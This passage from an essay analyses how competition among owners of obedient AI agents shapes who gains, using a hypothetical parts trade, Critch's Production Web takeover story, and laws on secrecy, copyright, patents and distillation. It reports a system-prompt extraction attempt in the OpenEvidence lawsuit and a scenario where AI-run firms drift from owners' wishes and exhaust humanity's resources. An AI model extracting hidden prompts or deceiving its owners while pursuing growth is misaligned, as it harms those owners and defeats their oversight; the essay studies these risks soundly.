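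Equal shares also don't prevent waste. Suppose Harrow and Tansley have 50 units each and compete for a contract worth 100, which the customer divides in proportion to what each has spent on advertising. If Tansley spends 25, Harrow does best by spending 25 too, and vice versa. Each gets half the contract and finishes with 75 units. If they had agreed to spend one unit each, both would have finished with 99. Each holds half the total either way, so a measure of shares would not show the loss.

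The promise that owners can decide later what to do with their influence has a similar weakness. Christiano pictures a period of competition, after which people work out what they want and use what they have saved. While the competition lasts, an owner who spends resources on anything other than competing loses some of his share. He may hold a tenth of the trade for the rest of his life without ever having a good time to use it for what he wanted.

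## Whether owners become interchangeable hosts

An owner who can't change how his agent works without losing ground has less control than his share of the trade suggests. He may be little more than a host for the winning strategy, which uses his money and vans but would do just as well with somebody else's. The argument for this view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Winning configurations soon reach every owner.
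2. An owner who declines them loses ground to those who don't.
3. An obedient agent works equally well for any owner.
4. Which strategies prevail therefore depends on what they earn and not on who the owners are.

If the argument is sound, early stocking would have taken over the trade even if the ten parts dealers had been ten other people. Owners would be interchangeable in that sense, but they might still differ in how they use their profits. One dealer may spend his on the village school and another on racehorses, and the premises don't cover that choice.

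### Whether every owner gets the winning configuration

Rivals can match Harrow's rented model in a day but may need years to match its records, so how soon a configuration reaches everyone depends on what it contains. Future AIs may share more than today's do. Beren (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, imagines AIs that pass parts of their minds, such as weights, directly to each other. He compares this to bacteria exchanging genes and thinks it could make AIs more alike.

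Intense competition doesn't always leave a single winner. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Beren, 2026) gives the example of plankton. Many species compete fiercely for the same sunlight in much the same water, yet none has replaced all the others. One reason is that energy spent on one ability isn't available for another, so no species can be best at everything. Another is that when a species becomes common, others do well by specialising against it.

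Owners can be interchangeable even when they use different strategies. If early stocking becomes less profitable as it spreads, the trade might settle with seven dealers stocking early and three waiting, but any seven of the ten could be the ones stocking early. Owners are harder to exchange when a strategy needs something that few of them have. If only four of the ten dealers have depots near the farms, early stocking may have only four possible hosts.

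### Owners who can afford to decline

A small dealer that gives up the winning strategy soon loses most of its share, but a large one takes longer to fall behind its rivals. Suppose Fairholt starts with 40 units of resources and grows by 5% a period, while each of its nine rivals starts with 10 units and grows by 20%. After ten periods, Fairholt is still the largest dealer, although its share has fallen from 30.8% to 10.5%.

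Beren doubts that this kind of slack does much good, because he thinks creatures under little selection pressure mostly drift, and most changes away from what works are bad. That may be right about species, which vary at random, but Fairholt's owner can use his slack deliberately, for example to keep requiring a manager's signature that he believes prevents expensive mistakes.

A protected market can shelter an owner for longer. The only parts dealer on an island may keep his customers. His share of the whole trade will shrink, but he won't go out of business as long as mainland rivals can't reach the island. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) makes the same distinction. Agents who care about more than growth could lose all their resources and die out, or they could survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, with an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth. Bostrom doubts that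 they could hold off their competitors in the long run.

Some owners may not want to grow. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) suggests that even very advanced AIs may have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies, because extra resources bring them less and less benefit. A dealer who has enough money might ignore his rivals' growth for the same reason. But unless nearly all dealers feel the same way, most of the trade will end up with those who want more.

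The number of competitors may matter too. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a talk in which Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition can leave citizens' welfare intact under some conditions, such as when only two states compete. Plausibly, two rivals can watch each other and match each other's restraint, which is much harder for ten. An owner who declines the winning strategy therefore loses some of his share in most crowded markets, but he isn't necessarily ruined.

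### Two owners exchange agents

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates three things that people often confuse: labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a security guard for their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' values direct it, and the children are what the parents value. An obedient AI agent supplies labour in the same way.

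Suppose Harrow and Tansley are equally large and both earn 20% a period from early stocking. Harrow's owner reinvests everything. Tansley's owner gives a quarter of the yield to the village school, so his firm grows by 15% a period. After ten periods, the two owners swap agents.

If each agent obeys its new owner, the agents, rather than the owners, are interchangeable. Tansley keeps paying for the school, and after twenty periods Harrow has about 70% of the two firms' combined resources and Tansley 30%, just as they would have had without the exchange.

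However, the goal is part of the configuration, and an owner may adopt it along with the rest. Tansley's owner might conclude that Harrow's agent succeeded because it was ordered to reinvest everything, and leave that order in place. If Harrow's owner likewise keeps up the payments to the school, each firm will have grown for ten periods at each rate, and the two will end up equal because their growth followed the agents.

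An obedient agent wouldn't drop the school against its owner's wishes. But the owner may change his wishes to fit the agent, or may never have thought about some of the goals that came with it. So an agent can be equally skilful for any owner, but it will produce the same growth only for owners who ask it for the same things.

### Equal strategies and unequal goals

Copying a strategy can expose differences in the owners' goals to selection. While only one of two firms has the better strategy, their owners' goals may hardly matter. If only Tansley stocked early and Harrow grew by 5%, Tansley could pay for the school and still grow three times as fast as Harrow. Once both firms stock early, the payments to the school are the only difference left, so they determine which firm grows faster.

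If both firms start with 10 units, Harrow has 383 after twenty periods and Tansley has 164, which gives the 70% and 30%. More generally, let *g* be the yield per period, *s* the part of it that one owner spends and *t* the number of periods. If the other owner spends nothing,

spender's share = 1 / (1 + [(1 + *g*) / (1 + (1 − *s*)*g*)]ᵗ).

With a yield of 20%, the shares are as follows.

| Part of the yield spent | Spender's share after 20 periods | Spender's share after 50 periods |
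|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.2% | 47.9% |
| 5% | 45.8% | 39.7% |
| 25% | 29.9% | 10.6% |
| 50% | 14.9% | 1.3% |

An owner with modest aims falls behind slowly. The figures in the last column also hold only if the firm that reinvests everything grows about 9,100-fold, but a seller of tractor parts could not grow that much. Selection among goals has much less effect in a trade that soon stops growing.

An owner can still be better off with a smaller share. Tansley's owner gives the school half a unit in the first period and about seven units in the twentieth. If he only wants to pay for teachers, he is doing better every year. But he is worse off if he wants something that goes to the highest bidder, such as the field next to the school.

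He could also reinvest everything for twenty periods and then give it all to the school, though the children who grew up in the meantime would get nothing. The school would receive 383 units, whereas the yearly payments would have come to only 51 by then, with 164 still in the firm. Selection therefore works against spending early, not against caring about schools.

Some spending pays for itself. Parents may buy their belts from Tansley because he paid for the school, but their business would have to raise his firm's yield from 20% to about 26.7% for it to keep up with Harrow. Bostrom considers a similar hope that play and art could survive because they show their owners' strength. He is sceptical, partly because an audit could provide the same information more cheaply. A farmer's agent could likewise check Tansley's accounts without looking at the school, although an audit wouldn't replace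 the parents' gratitude.

If Tansley's owner sees Harrow pulling ahead, he may copy its goal as well and stop paying for the school. Both firms then grow by 20%, so neither gains on the other, but the school's share of their combined yield drops immediately from 12.5% to zero. If Tansley had kept paying and lost ground, that share would still have been 7.5% after twenty periods. Copying a goal can therefore protect an owner while eliminating what he used to care about much faster than competition would have.

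### Carlsmith's worry and the replies to it

Carlsmith asks whether good values can survive competition in the very long run, even if AIs do what their owners want. He thinks this question is the clearest way to explain why gradual disempowerment still frightens many people when they imagine alignment solved.

Carlsmith sets aside waste that every competitor would prefer to avoid, such as an arms race, because the competitors could in principle agree to stop. The harder problem is rivals whose values give them an advantage. The strategy-stealing assumption rules this out by treating competitors as what he calls "identical except with what you do with the resources you gather".

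The assumption fails against what Carlsmith calls locusts, agents that want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for no further purpose. A locust might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Nobody who had a use for the galaxy would do that, and offering the locust an agreement to save it would be pointless because the locust wants to burn it. He later regretted the name because it makes these agents sound like pests, and suggested "power maximizer" instead.

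Selection can also affect less extreme owners. Carlsmith thinks there is pressure toward valuing growth for its own sake, because someone who does may have an advantage over someone who treats it as a means. Owners may also gain by never asking whether a profitable method is cruel, or by not caring whether their successors share their values, which saves the effort of making sure.

The obvious remedy is to stop such values from arising or gaining power. Carlsmith finds this frightening too, because it might take a lot of control from above and could end in tyranny or stagnation. He still thinks the best futures would probably need a lot of that control.

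One member of Carlsmith's audience objected that any values can put their holders at a disadvantage, so bad owners might suffer as often as good ones. Carlsmith conceded that he had been picking whichever rival would beat the good values, and that real competition might never produce that rival. But he still thought that scruples such as refusing to lie could be a disadvantage against many kinds of opponents.

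Another objection, about space, is that whoever reaches resources first may be able to defend them fairly easily. A commenter on the transcript put the chance of this at about 80%, so leaving locusts alone might lose only a fifth of the future's value. A parts dealer can't rely on being first, because his customers can leave at any time.

People who want to fill the universe with happy lives could also expand as fast as a locust and start creating those lives once nothing is left to claim, just as Tansley's owner could reinvest first and pay for the school later. This works only if the race ends and they still want the same thing by then.

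Another questioner suggested that competition rewards goodness, because firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to what people want in proportion to their money. If owners who reinvest everything come to hold 70% of the resources, most of what is for sale will eventually be things that help them grow.

Beren is more hopeful, arguing that competition produced kindness and fairness because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. He expects this to happen again among AIs under conditions including roughly equal power, gains from trade and a memory of past dealings. Ten equal dealers who meet every harvest fit these conditions well, so selection may favour owners who keep their promises. It is less likely to protect the school, since children have nothing to offer the other dealers. And if one owner reaches 70% of the trade, the rest can't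 resist him even together, so he has less reason to cooperate.

### Processes that continue whoever takes part

Carlsmith worries about which owners gain from competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) considers processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the rest keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times without changing where the group is going. It can even be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to keep one person away.

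Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains that such processes are easier to understand through roles, such as producer and consumer, than through particular firms.

Critch illustrates this with a story he calls the Production Web. Software that was meant to assist managers turns out to be able to replace them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with each other, until together they can build almost anything without outside help. Goods become so cheap that nobody can persuade a court that the companies are doing harm. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them happy. By the time everyone is sure of the harm, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

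Critch then varies who does what. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, some banks automate themselves, whereas in the original, companies stopped using banks. Each version ends the same way because the pressure to produce faster doesn't change.

He also mentions that one could treat such a process as an agent running on "host agents" if it continues when somebody interferes with one of them, though he advises against this view. The spread of early stocking passes that test, because the other eight rivals still copy Harrow if Tansley closes. The invention of early stocking might not pass, because if Harrow had closed a year earlier, it might have been a long time before somebody else thought of it.

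Critics commenting on the post objected that the companies' AIs are not obedient. The shareholders presumably want to stay alive, so an obedient AI chief executive would warn them and protect some of the farmland. Critch even describes the companies' real objectives as opaque products of early training. He replied that boards would give up control gradually. Each board would tell its AI to consult it less often because meetings slowed the company down, while wishing that other boards would stop doing the same. One critic answered that an AI that keeps its owner happy for now while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a central example of misalignment.

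The critic also argued that owners lose very little by caring about something besides growth. He estimated that if one owner saved 95% of his income while everyone else saved 99%, that owner's share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, the fall is only about 31%. Other critics pointed out that big companies can stay inefficient for years, and that a few powerful governments with honest AI advisers would have strong reason to stop a process that was about to kill their leaders.

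The critics are right about the story's ending. An obedient agent would warn its owner before he suffocated, and owners who all heard the same warning would have a strong reason to agree on limits. But the interchangeable-hosts argument depends only on the claim that a profitable way of working will spread regardless of which firms adopt it first, and that can be just as true when every agent is obedient.

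### An owner dies and his agent carries on

Suppose Harrow's owner dies and leaves the firm to a trust, with orders to let the agent run the business as before and to reinvest all the profits. Early stocking didn't depend on him, so the next harvest goes just as it would have if he were alive, and the farmers notice no difference.

The dead owner's wishes still decide where the money goes, but he can no longer change them. If he had lived, he might have decided at seventy that the firm was big enough and given half of it to a hospital. His agent could have asked him whether he still wanted the firm to grow. Now the agent has only his written instructions, which will seem less relevant each year.

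Suppose another dealer dies and leaves an equally large firm to a trust that pays a quarter of its yield to his children. The trust grows by 15% a period and falls behind Harrow's, as Tansley did. Among trusts that use the same strategy, those that pay nobody will grow fastest. Funds that do nothing but grow could eventually own much of the trade, even if each founder meant the money to be useful one day. They would behave rather like Carlsmith's locusts, although nobody involved valued growth for its own sake.

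This holds only if the trustees cannot change the instructions. If they can start paying a hospital, living people are again deciding what the money is for, and it matters who the trustees are.

### When "host" is the right word

An owner is a host in the fullest sense if others could run the strategy about as profitably, it would continue without him, and he can't afford to give it up. He must also have adopted the strategy's goal or want what every other owner wants, so that replacing him wouldn't change where the money goes. An example is a dealer who copied all of Harrow's instructions, reinvests only because Harrow does, and would go bankrupt if he stopped.

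Tansley's owner is a host only in a narrower sense. The term accurately describes how the strategy spreads, but it is misleading about what the trade is for. If he sold his firm to a stranger, early stocking would do just as well, but the school might close.

The word also misleads when a strategy depends on something only one owner has, such as the last warehouse near the farms, because the strategy would do worse if he left. It misleads, too, when the owners can agree to change the strategy together, as the ten dealers could if they all brought back the manager's signature.

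Even an owner who acts alone can give his agent orders, which a person with flu can't do with the virus. Tansley's owner, for example, can tell his obedient agent that it must wait for a signature, starting tomorrow. If his growth then drops to 5% for one period while the other nine dealers grow by 20%, his share of the trade will fall from 10% to 8.9%.

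## How secrecy, law and licensing change who gains

Tansley's owner can give his agent any order, but he may not know Harrow's orders, or may not be allowed to use them. Harrow can hide what its agent does, sue a rival who copies it, or let rivals use the strategy for a fee. These choices affect how soon rivals can copy the strategy, how well they copy it, and whether Harrow gets paid.

### What Harrow can hide

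Harrow can hide its customer records, its forecast rule and most of its agent's workflow, because only its own staff and suppliers deal with them. Rivals can still see its prices, its vans and what its agent tells farmers, and from these they can infer some of what is hidden. The law firm Mayer Brown points out that an AI system exists to respond to requests, so a rival can use requests to extract its secrets.

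Secrecy lengthens the copying lag and makes copies worse, since a rival who sees only Harrow's vans can't copy its forecast rule. But nobody pays Harrow for keeping the rule secret, so it gains only by growing while the secret lasts.

In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. If Harrow spent two years working out early stocking, rivals who began imitating it at once would need about 1.4 years, which would leave Harrow with 11.8% of the trade. A rival who only has to change a setting would need far less time.

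Two surveys asked research managers in American industry how well different methods protect their innovations. For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Richard Levin and colleagues asked 650 managers to score each method from 1 to 7. Levin's colleagues included Nelson and Winter, who had compared routines to genes five years earlier. For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh asked 1,478 research laboratories what percentage of their innovations each method had protected effectively.

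| Method | Levin: products | Levin: processes | Cohen: products | Cohen: processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Being first | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |

In the earlier survey, secrecy worked better for processes, which a firm uses internally, than for products, which anyone can buy and take apart. Harrow's early stocking is a process and its agent's answers to farmers are a product, so Harrow should find the stocking easier to protect.

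These are managers' opinions from before modern AI, which makes secrets harder to keep in one way and easier in another. An agent's instructions are text, which is easier to carry away than a factory worker's skill. But unlike a tractor maker, who has to give buyers the machine, an owner who runs his agent on his own computers can sell its answers without handing over the program.

### Trade secrets

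The law can help Harrow keep its secrets. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A European Union directive from the same year has a similar definition. Under both, a rival may discover the secret independently or work it out by studying a product he obtained lawfully. The directive allows a contract to restrict such study in some cases.

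Tansley may therefore watch Harrow's vans, and its agent may work out early stocking independently, but Tansley may not bribe Harrow's sales manager for the customer records. Those rules are settled, but what counts as lawfully studying an AI agent is less clear.

OpenEvidence, an American company that makes an AI tool for doctors, sued its Canadian rival Pathway Medical in February 2025 for trying to extract its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user's question. According to OpenEvidence's complaint, one of Pathway's founders asked about the antibiotic bacitracin and added a misspelt request for the prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence also accused Pathway of stealing medical credentials to get access.

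According to JD Supra, Pathway replied that questioning a public interface in this way is lawful reverse engineering. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether instructions can still be a trade secret if the model freely discloses them.

The court never ruled on Pathway's argument. OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025 after Doximity, which it was suing over similar allegations, bought Pathway, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again and planned to press the allegations in another suit. If a court ever accepts Pathway's argument, rivals will be free to use any prompt that a user can get an agent to reveal. But a court could decide a case like this one on stolen credentials alone, without ruling on that argument.

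An older case, *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), suggests that scale may matter. A federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of life-insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone was free to look up a single quote. A judge might view millions of questions to an AI model the same way. However, the bot only had to collect an existing database, while a student model has to learn a skill from its examples.

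Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave. Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its staff and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit for the second time, without allowing xAI to amend its complaint again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning that asking a new employee about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft. By that reasoning, Tansley can hire Harrow's sales manager and ask about his old job, but should tell him not to bring Harrow's files.

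### Copyright

Copyright protects the wording of Harrow's prompt better than the ideas in it. If a person wrote five pages of instructions for the agent, US law probably protects them as a piece of writing, so Tansley can't just paste them into its own agent. But US copyright doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, so Tansley can have a language model reword the instructions in seconds.

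Weights are harder to classify, because a training program calculates them and US copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed that requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture said by the machine's owner to have been made by the machine alone. Whether weights qualify for copyright is untested. The answers Harrow's agent writes to farmers probably don't qualify unless a person shaped them a good deal, so Tansley could train a model on them without infringing any copyright of Harrow's.

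The closest case on training a competitor concerns text that people wrote. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, trained a legal research tool on headnotes, short summaries of points of law that editors write for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes (Legal Tech Monitor, 2025). He rejected its defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission, and noted that Ross was building a tool to compete with Westlaw.

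Ross appealed. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* lists the two questions before the appeals court. The first is whether a short quotation or paraphrase of a court's decision can be copyrighted. The second is whether training on the headnotes is fair use if none of the tool's output infringes copyright.

At the hearing on June 11, 2026, the judges spent much of their time on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw (Ritti and Whitford, 2026, *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability*). Ross conceded that the two products are the same to a user "at some level", according to the law firm Sterne Kessler (2026). Ross relied on an April ruling in which the same court found that a website had probably made fair use of building standards by republishing them after they became law. Ross's appeal was still undecided in July, when Stevens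 & Lee published *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* (2026).

Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, notes that Ross competes more directly with Thomson Reuters, which owns the text, than Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI do with the copyright owners in the larger suits against them. In that respect the case is a good match for Tansley. But even a complete victory for Thomson Reuters might not help Harrow, because an agent, not an editor, wrote Harrow's answers.

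### Patents

A patent would protect Harrow much more than copyright would, because it covers the method itself and would stop even a rival who discovered early stocking independently. A patent normally lasts twenty years from the application. If it kept all nine rivals on strategy B for twenty harvests, Harrow would own about 62% of the trade. In exchange, Harrow would have to publish how the method works, and anyone could use it once the patent expired.

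Mansfield and his colleagues estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by only 11%, and that rivals imitated about 60% of the successful patented products they studied within four years.

Harrow might not get a patent. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court held that carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected patents on using machine learning to schedule live events, holding that applying standard methods to a new kind of data isn't enough. Using a weather forecast to decide where to put belts looks very similar. A new way of training models has a better chance because it improves the technology itself, but that helps model developers more than parts dealers.

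### Contracts that forbid training a rival

Copyright and patents leave much of an agent unprotected, so AI companies rely heavily on contracts. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms require its permission to do so. Harrow could set a similar condition for anyone who queries its agent.

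A contract binds only those who agree to it. If Tansley accepts Harrow's terms and then distils the agent, Harrow can sue for breach. But if Tansley instead buys a file of saved answers from a broker, it may never have accepted those terms.

Contract terms that protect a model's answers are largely untested in court. The day after Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of breaking its terms, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the company had not yet announced any lawsuits. American courts may also refuse to enforce some of these terms. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge dismissed the social network X's claims against a company that had collected its users' public posts, partly because X was in effect using its terms to create a private copyright. A court could object to AI companies' terms for the same reason, if copyright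 law leaves others free to copy a model's answers.

Companies also use software to defend against copying. Anthropic says it has built tools that detect patterns of distillation in its traffic, and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. If this works, copies will be less faithful even when the copier is beyond the reach of the courts.

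### Government measures against distillation

In April 2026 the US government began to treat distillation by foreign competitors as more than a private dispute. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo in which the White House accused groups, mostly based in China, of using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models. The White House promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate and develop good defences, and explore ways to hold foreign copyists accountable. Lawfare found these commitments underwhelming.

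A bill in Congress, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would go further. It defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without permission in order to build or improve another model. The copier must also have evaded access controls, used false credentials or broken terms that specifically forbid such training. The government could infer the copier's purpose from the number, pattern and timing of their questions. Training that the model's owner allows is exempt.

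According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the US government could freeze foreign copyists' property and add them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. Because neither penalty would be mandatory, the government could use them to bargain.

The bill covers only foreign copiers of American-owned models, so it would not help Harrow against Tansley if both were American. If it worked, it would slow copying between countries but not among American owners.

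By the end of 2026 these plans had changed the law little. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 in April. Just Security expected that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill on December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes another bill, which would have the government's standards institute work with industry to define a distillation attack. Reuters wrote in November that distillation is not illegal. A copyist may still be liable for using stolen credentials or breaking a contract.

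Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions for covert distillation that amounts to theft of intellectual property, but nobody has said exactly which distillation counts as theft. Reuters reports that Chinese developers have asked their own regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection. Their government encourages distillation in manufacturing. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes its threat of "resolute countermeasures" if Washington uses the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

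Punishing the first copyist may not delay other copyists much. Just Security cites an analysis that found other Chinese laboratories pick up the extracted capabilities from models and methods that the first copyists publish. Sanctions on particular companies can't easily stop this. In the parts trade, one dealer who copied Harrow and posted the workflow online would reveal it to all nine.

People also disagree about how much distillation matters. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that American agencies call it "the critical core" of the accused companies' model development. But two people who know Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it is only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. If they are right, even a ban that stopped all distillation would slow the accused companies less than the agencies expect.

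### Charging rivals for the strategy

Harrow might do better to sell its strategy than to defend it. If all nine rivals adopt A at once and each pays Harrow 5% of its resources every period, they grow by 15% a period. That is less than Harrow's 20% but much more than the 5% they would get from B.

The fees stay in the trade, so the whole trade grows by 20% a period, while the rivals' part of it grows more slowly. If *f* is the fee as a fraction of a rival's resources at the start of a period, and *t* is the number of periods, then

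Harrow's share = 1 − 0.9 × [(1.2 − *f*) / 1.2]ᵗ.

With a fee of 5%, Harrow holds 41% of the trade after ten periods and 62% after twenty.

| Fee per period | Rivals' growth | Harrow's share after 10 periods | Harrow's share after 20 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 17.2% | 23.9% |
| 5% | 15% | 41.2% | 61.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 62.3% | 84.2% |
| 15% | 5% | 76.3% | 93.8% |

Twenty periods of exclusive use would also have given Harrow 61.6% of the trade, leaving its rivals the same small share as they have under the 5% licence. But everybody is richer under the licence. Harrow ends up with about 2,361 units of resources instead of 383, and each rival has 164 instead of 27.

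At 15%, the rivals grow exactly as fast with A as they would with B. Harrow then takes over the trade much sooner than if it refused to license, because it collects everything A earns in ten firms instead of one.

Harrow cannot charge 15% because its rivals might copy A for free. A dealer who waits two periods and then copies A will be larger after seven periods than one who pays 5% forever. If the dealer had to wait ten periods for a free copy, getting ahead would take 32 periods. Secrecy and law therefore affect the price of a licence even if nobody goes to court.

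The rivals could also pay for two periods and then copy. Harrow would end up with 17.3% of the trade, compared with 12.7% if it had sold no licences and they had copied at the same time.

These calculations assume that A works as well for ten firms as for one. If early stocking pays less as more firms adopt it, Harrow should sell fewer licences. On the earlier figures for that case, the ten firms together earn the most when A has 37.5% of the trade, so Harrow would want about three licensees.

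### A vendor that supplies everyone

Companies that rent out AI models are in much the same position as Harrow with its licences, except that they don't have to sell belts. Suppose a vendor starts with nothing, rents strategy A to all ten dealers for 5% of their resources a period, and earns 20% a period on its savings. It holds 35% of the combined resources after ten periods and 57% after twenty, even though each dealer still has a tenth of the trade.

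Real vendors keep much less than this. They spend a lot of their income on computing power and the next model, and rival vendors and free open-weight models push their prices down. A vendor with the only good agent could charge the dealers nearly all it was worth to them, but two vendors with equally good agents would each have a reason to undercut the other.

A single vendor also makes the dealers alike without any of them copying another. When it releases an improved agent, all ten can have it the same day, so nobody gains a lead. The dealers still instruct their agents, but many will keep the vendor's default settings. If those settings let the agent spend money without a manager's signature, the signature requirement may disappear from the trade even though no dealer decided to drop it.

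Improvements can also pass from customers to the vendor. If the contract lets the vendor learn from its customers' records, a trick that Tansley's owner teaches his agent may appear in every customer's agent in the next version. He would then lose the lead it gave him, even though he invented it and pays the vendor a fee.

### Would stronger protection be better?

The best reason to protect a winning strategy is that fast copying discourages people from paying to develop the next one. Anthropic similarly complains that competitors acquire its models' abilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them. Reuters also cites researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who trained a Chinese model partly on OpenAI's answers and warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

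Another reason is safety, since distillation can remove a model's safeguards. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) calls for the US government to go further than its April memo and address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. A congressional committee's report recommends treating model extraction as industrial espionage, according to Bloomberg's *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

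But longer protection moves ownership towards whoever was first, and the other nine dealers have to use a worse method while it lasts. The surveys also suggest that many inventors get most of what they need from being first, without help from a court.

The companies that ask for protection copy others too. Newsday reports that Anysphere, the San Francisco maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its latest product on an open model from Moonshot AI, one of the laboratories that Anthropic accuses. Moonshot had published that model for others to use, so the comparison isn't exact, but this case shows that an American company can gain from copying too. Lichtenberg notes that American AI companies defend their own collection of other people's data as fair use while calling for action against foreign copyists.

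Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill but wants to narrow it. She argues that federal sanctions shouldn't depend on terms of service, which companies write for themselves and change often. Under the bill as introduced, a company could turn a harmless use of its model into a possible reason for sanctions by adding a sentence to its terms. Maldonado would punish fraudulent accounts combined with systematic extraction, protect open-source work and security research, and require the government to publish a summary of its evidence against anyone it names.

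Something like her version seems right for rival owners generally. A law against fake accounts, stolen credentials and bribed employees would protect Harrow's records and discourage the cheapest kinds of copying. Tansley could still watch the vans, hire experienced people and discover early stocking on its own. The law wouldn't protect an inventor whose whole strategy is visible from the road, but the other nine dealers and the farmers benefit when such a strategy spreads quickly.

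The table compares the possibilities, using growth of 20% for A and 5% for B.

| Regime | Strategy A's share after 10 and 20 periods | Harrow's share after 10 and 20 periods | What selection favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free copying at once | 100%, 100% | 10%, 10% | The better strategy, whoever owns it |
| Secrecy that lasts five periods | 100%, 100% | 17.8%, 17.8% | Harrow at first, then the strategy |
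| Exclusive rights for twenty periods | 29.7%, 61.6% | 29.7%, 61.6% | Harrow, along with its opening hours and politics |
| Licensing to all rivals at 5% | 100%, 100% | 41.2%, 61.6% | The strategy, and whoever can charge for it |

When the exclusive rights expire, the remaining rivals can adopt A immediately, and A's share jumps from 61.6% to 100%. Harrow's share stays at 61.6%, because all ten firms then grow at the same rate.
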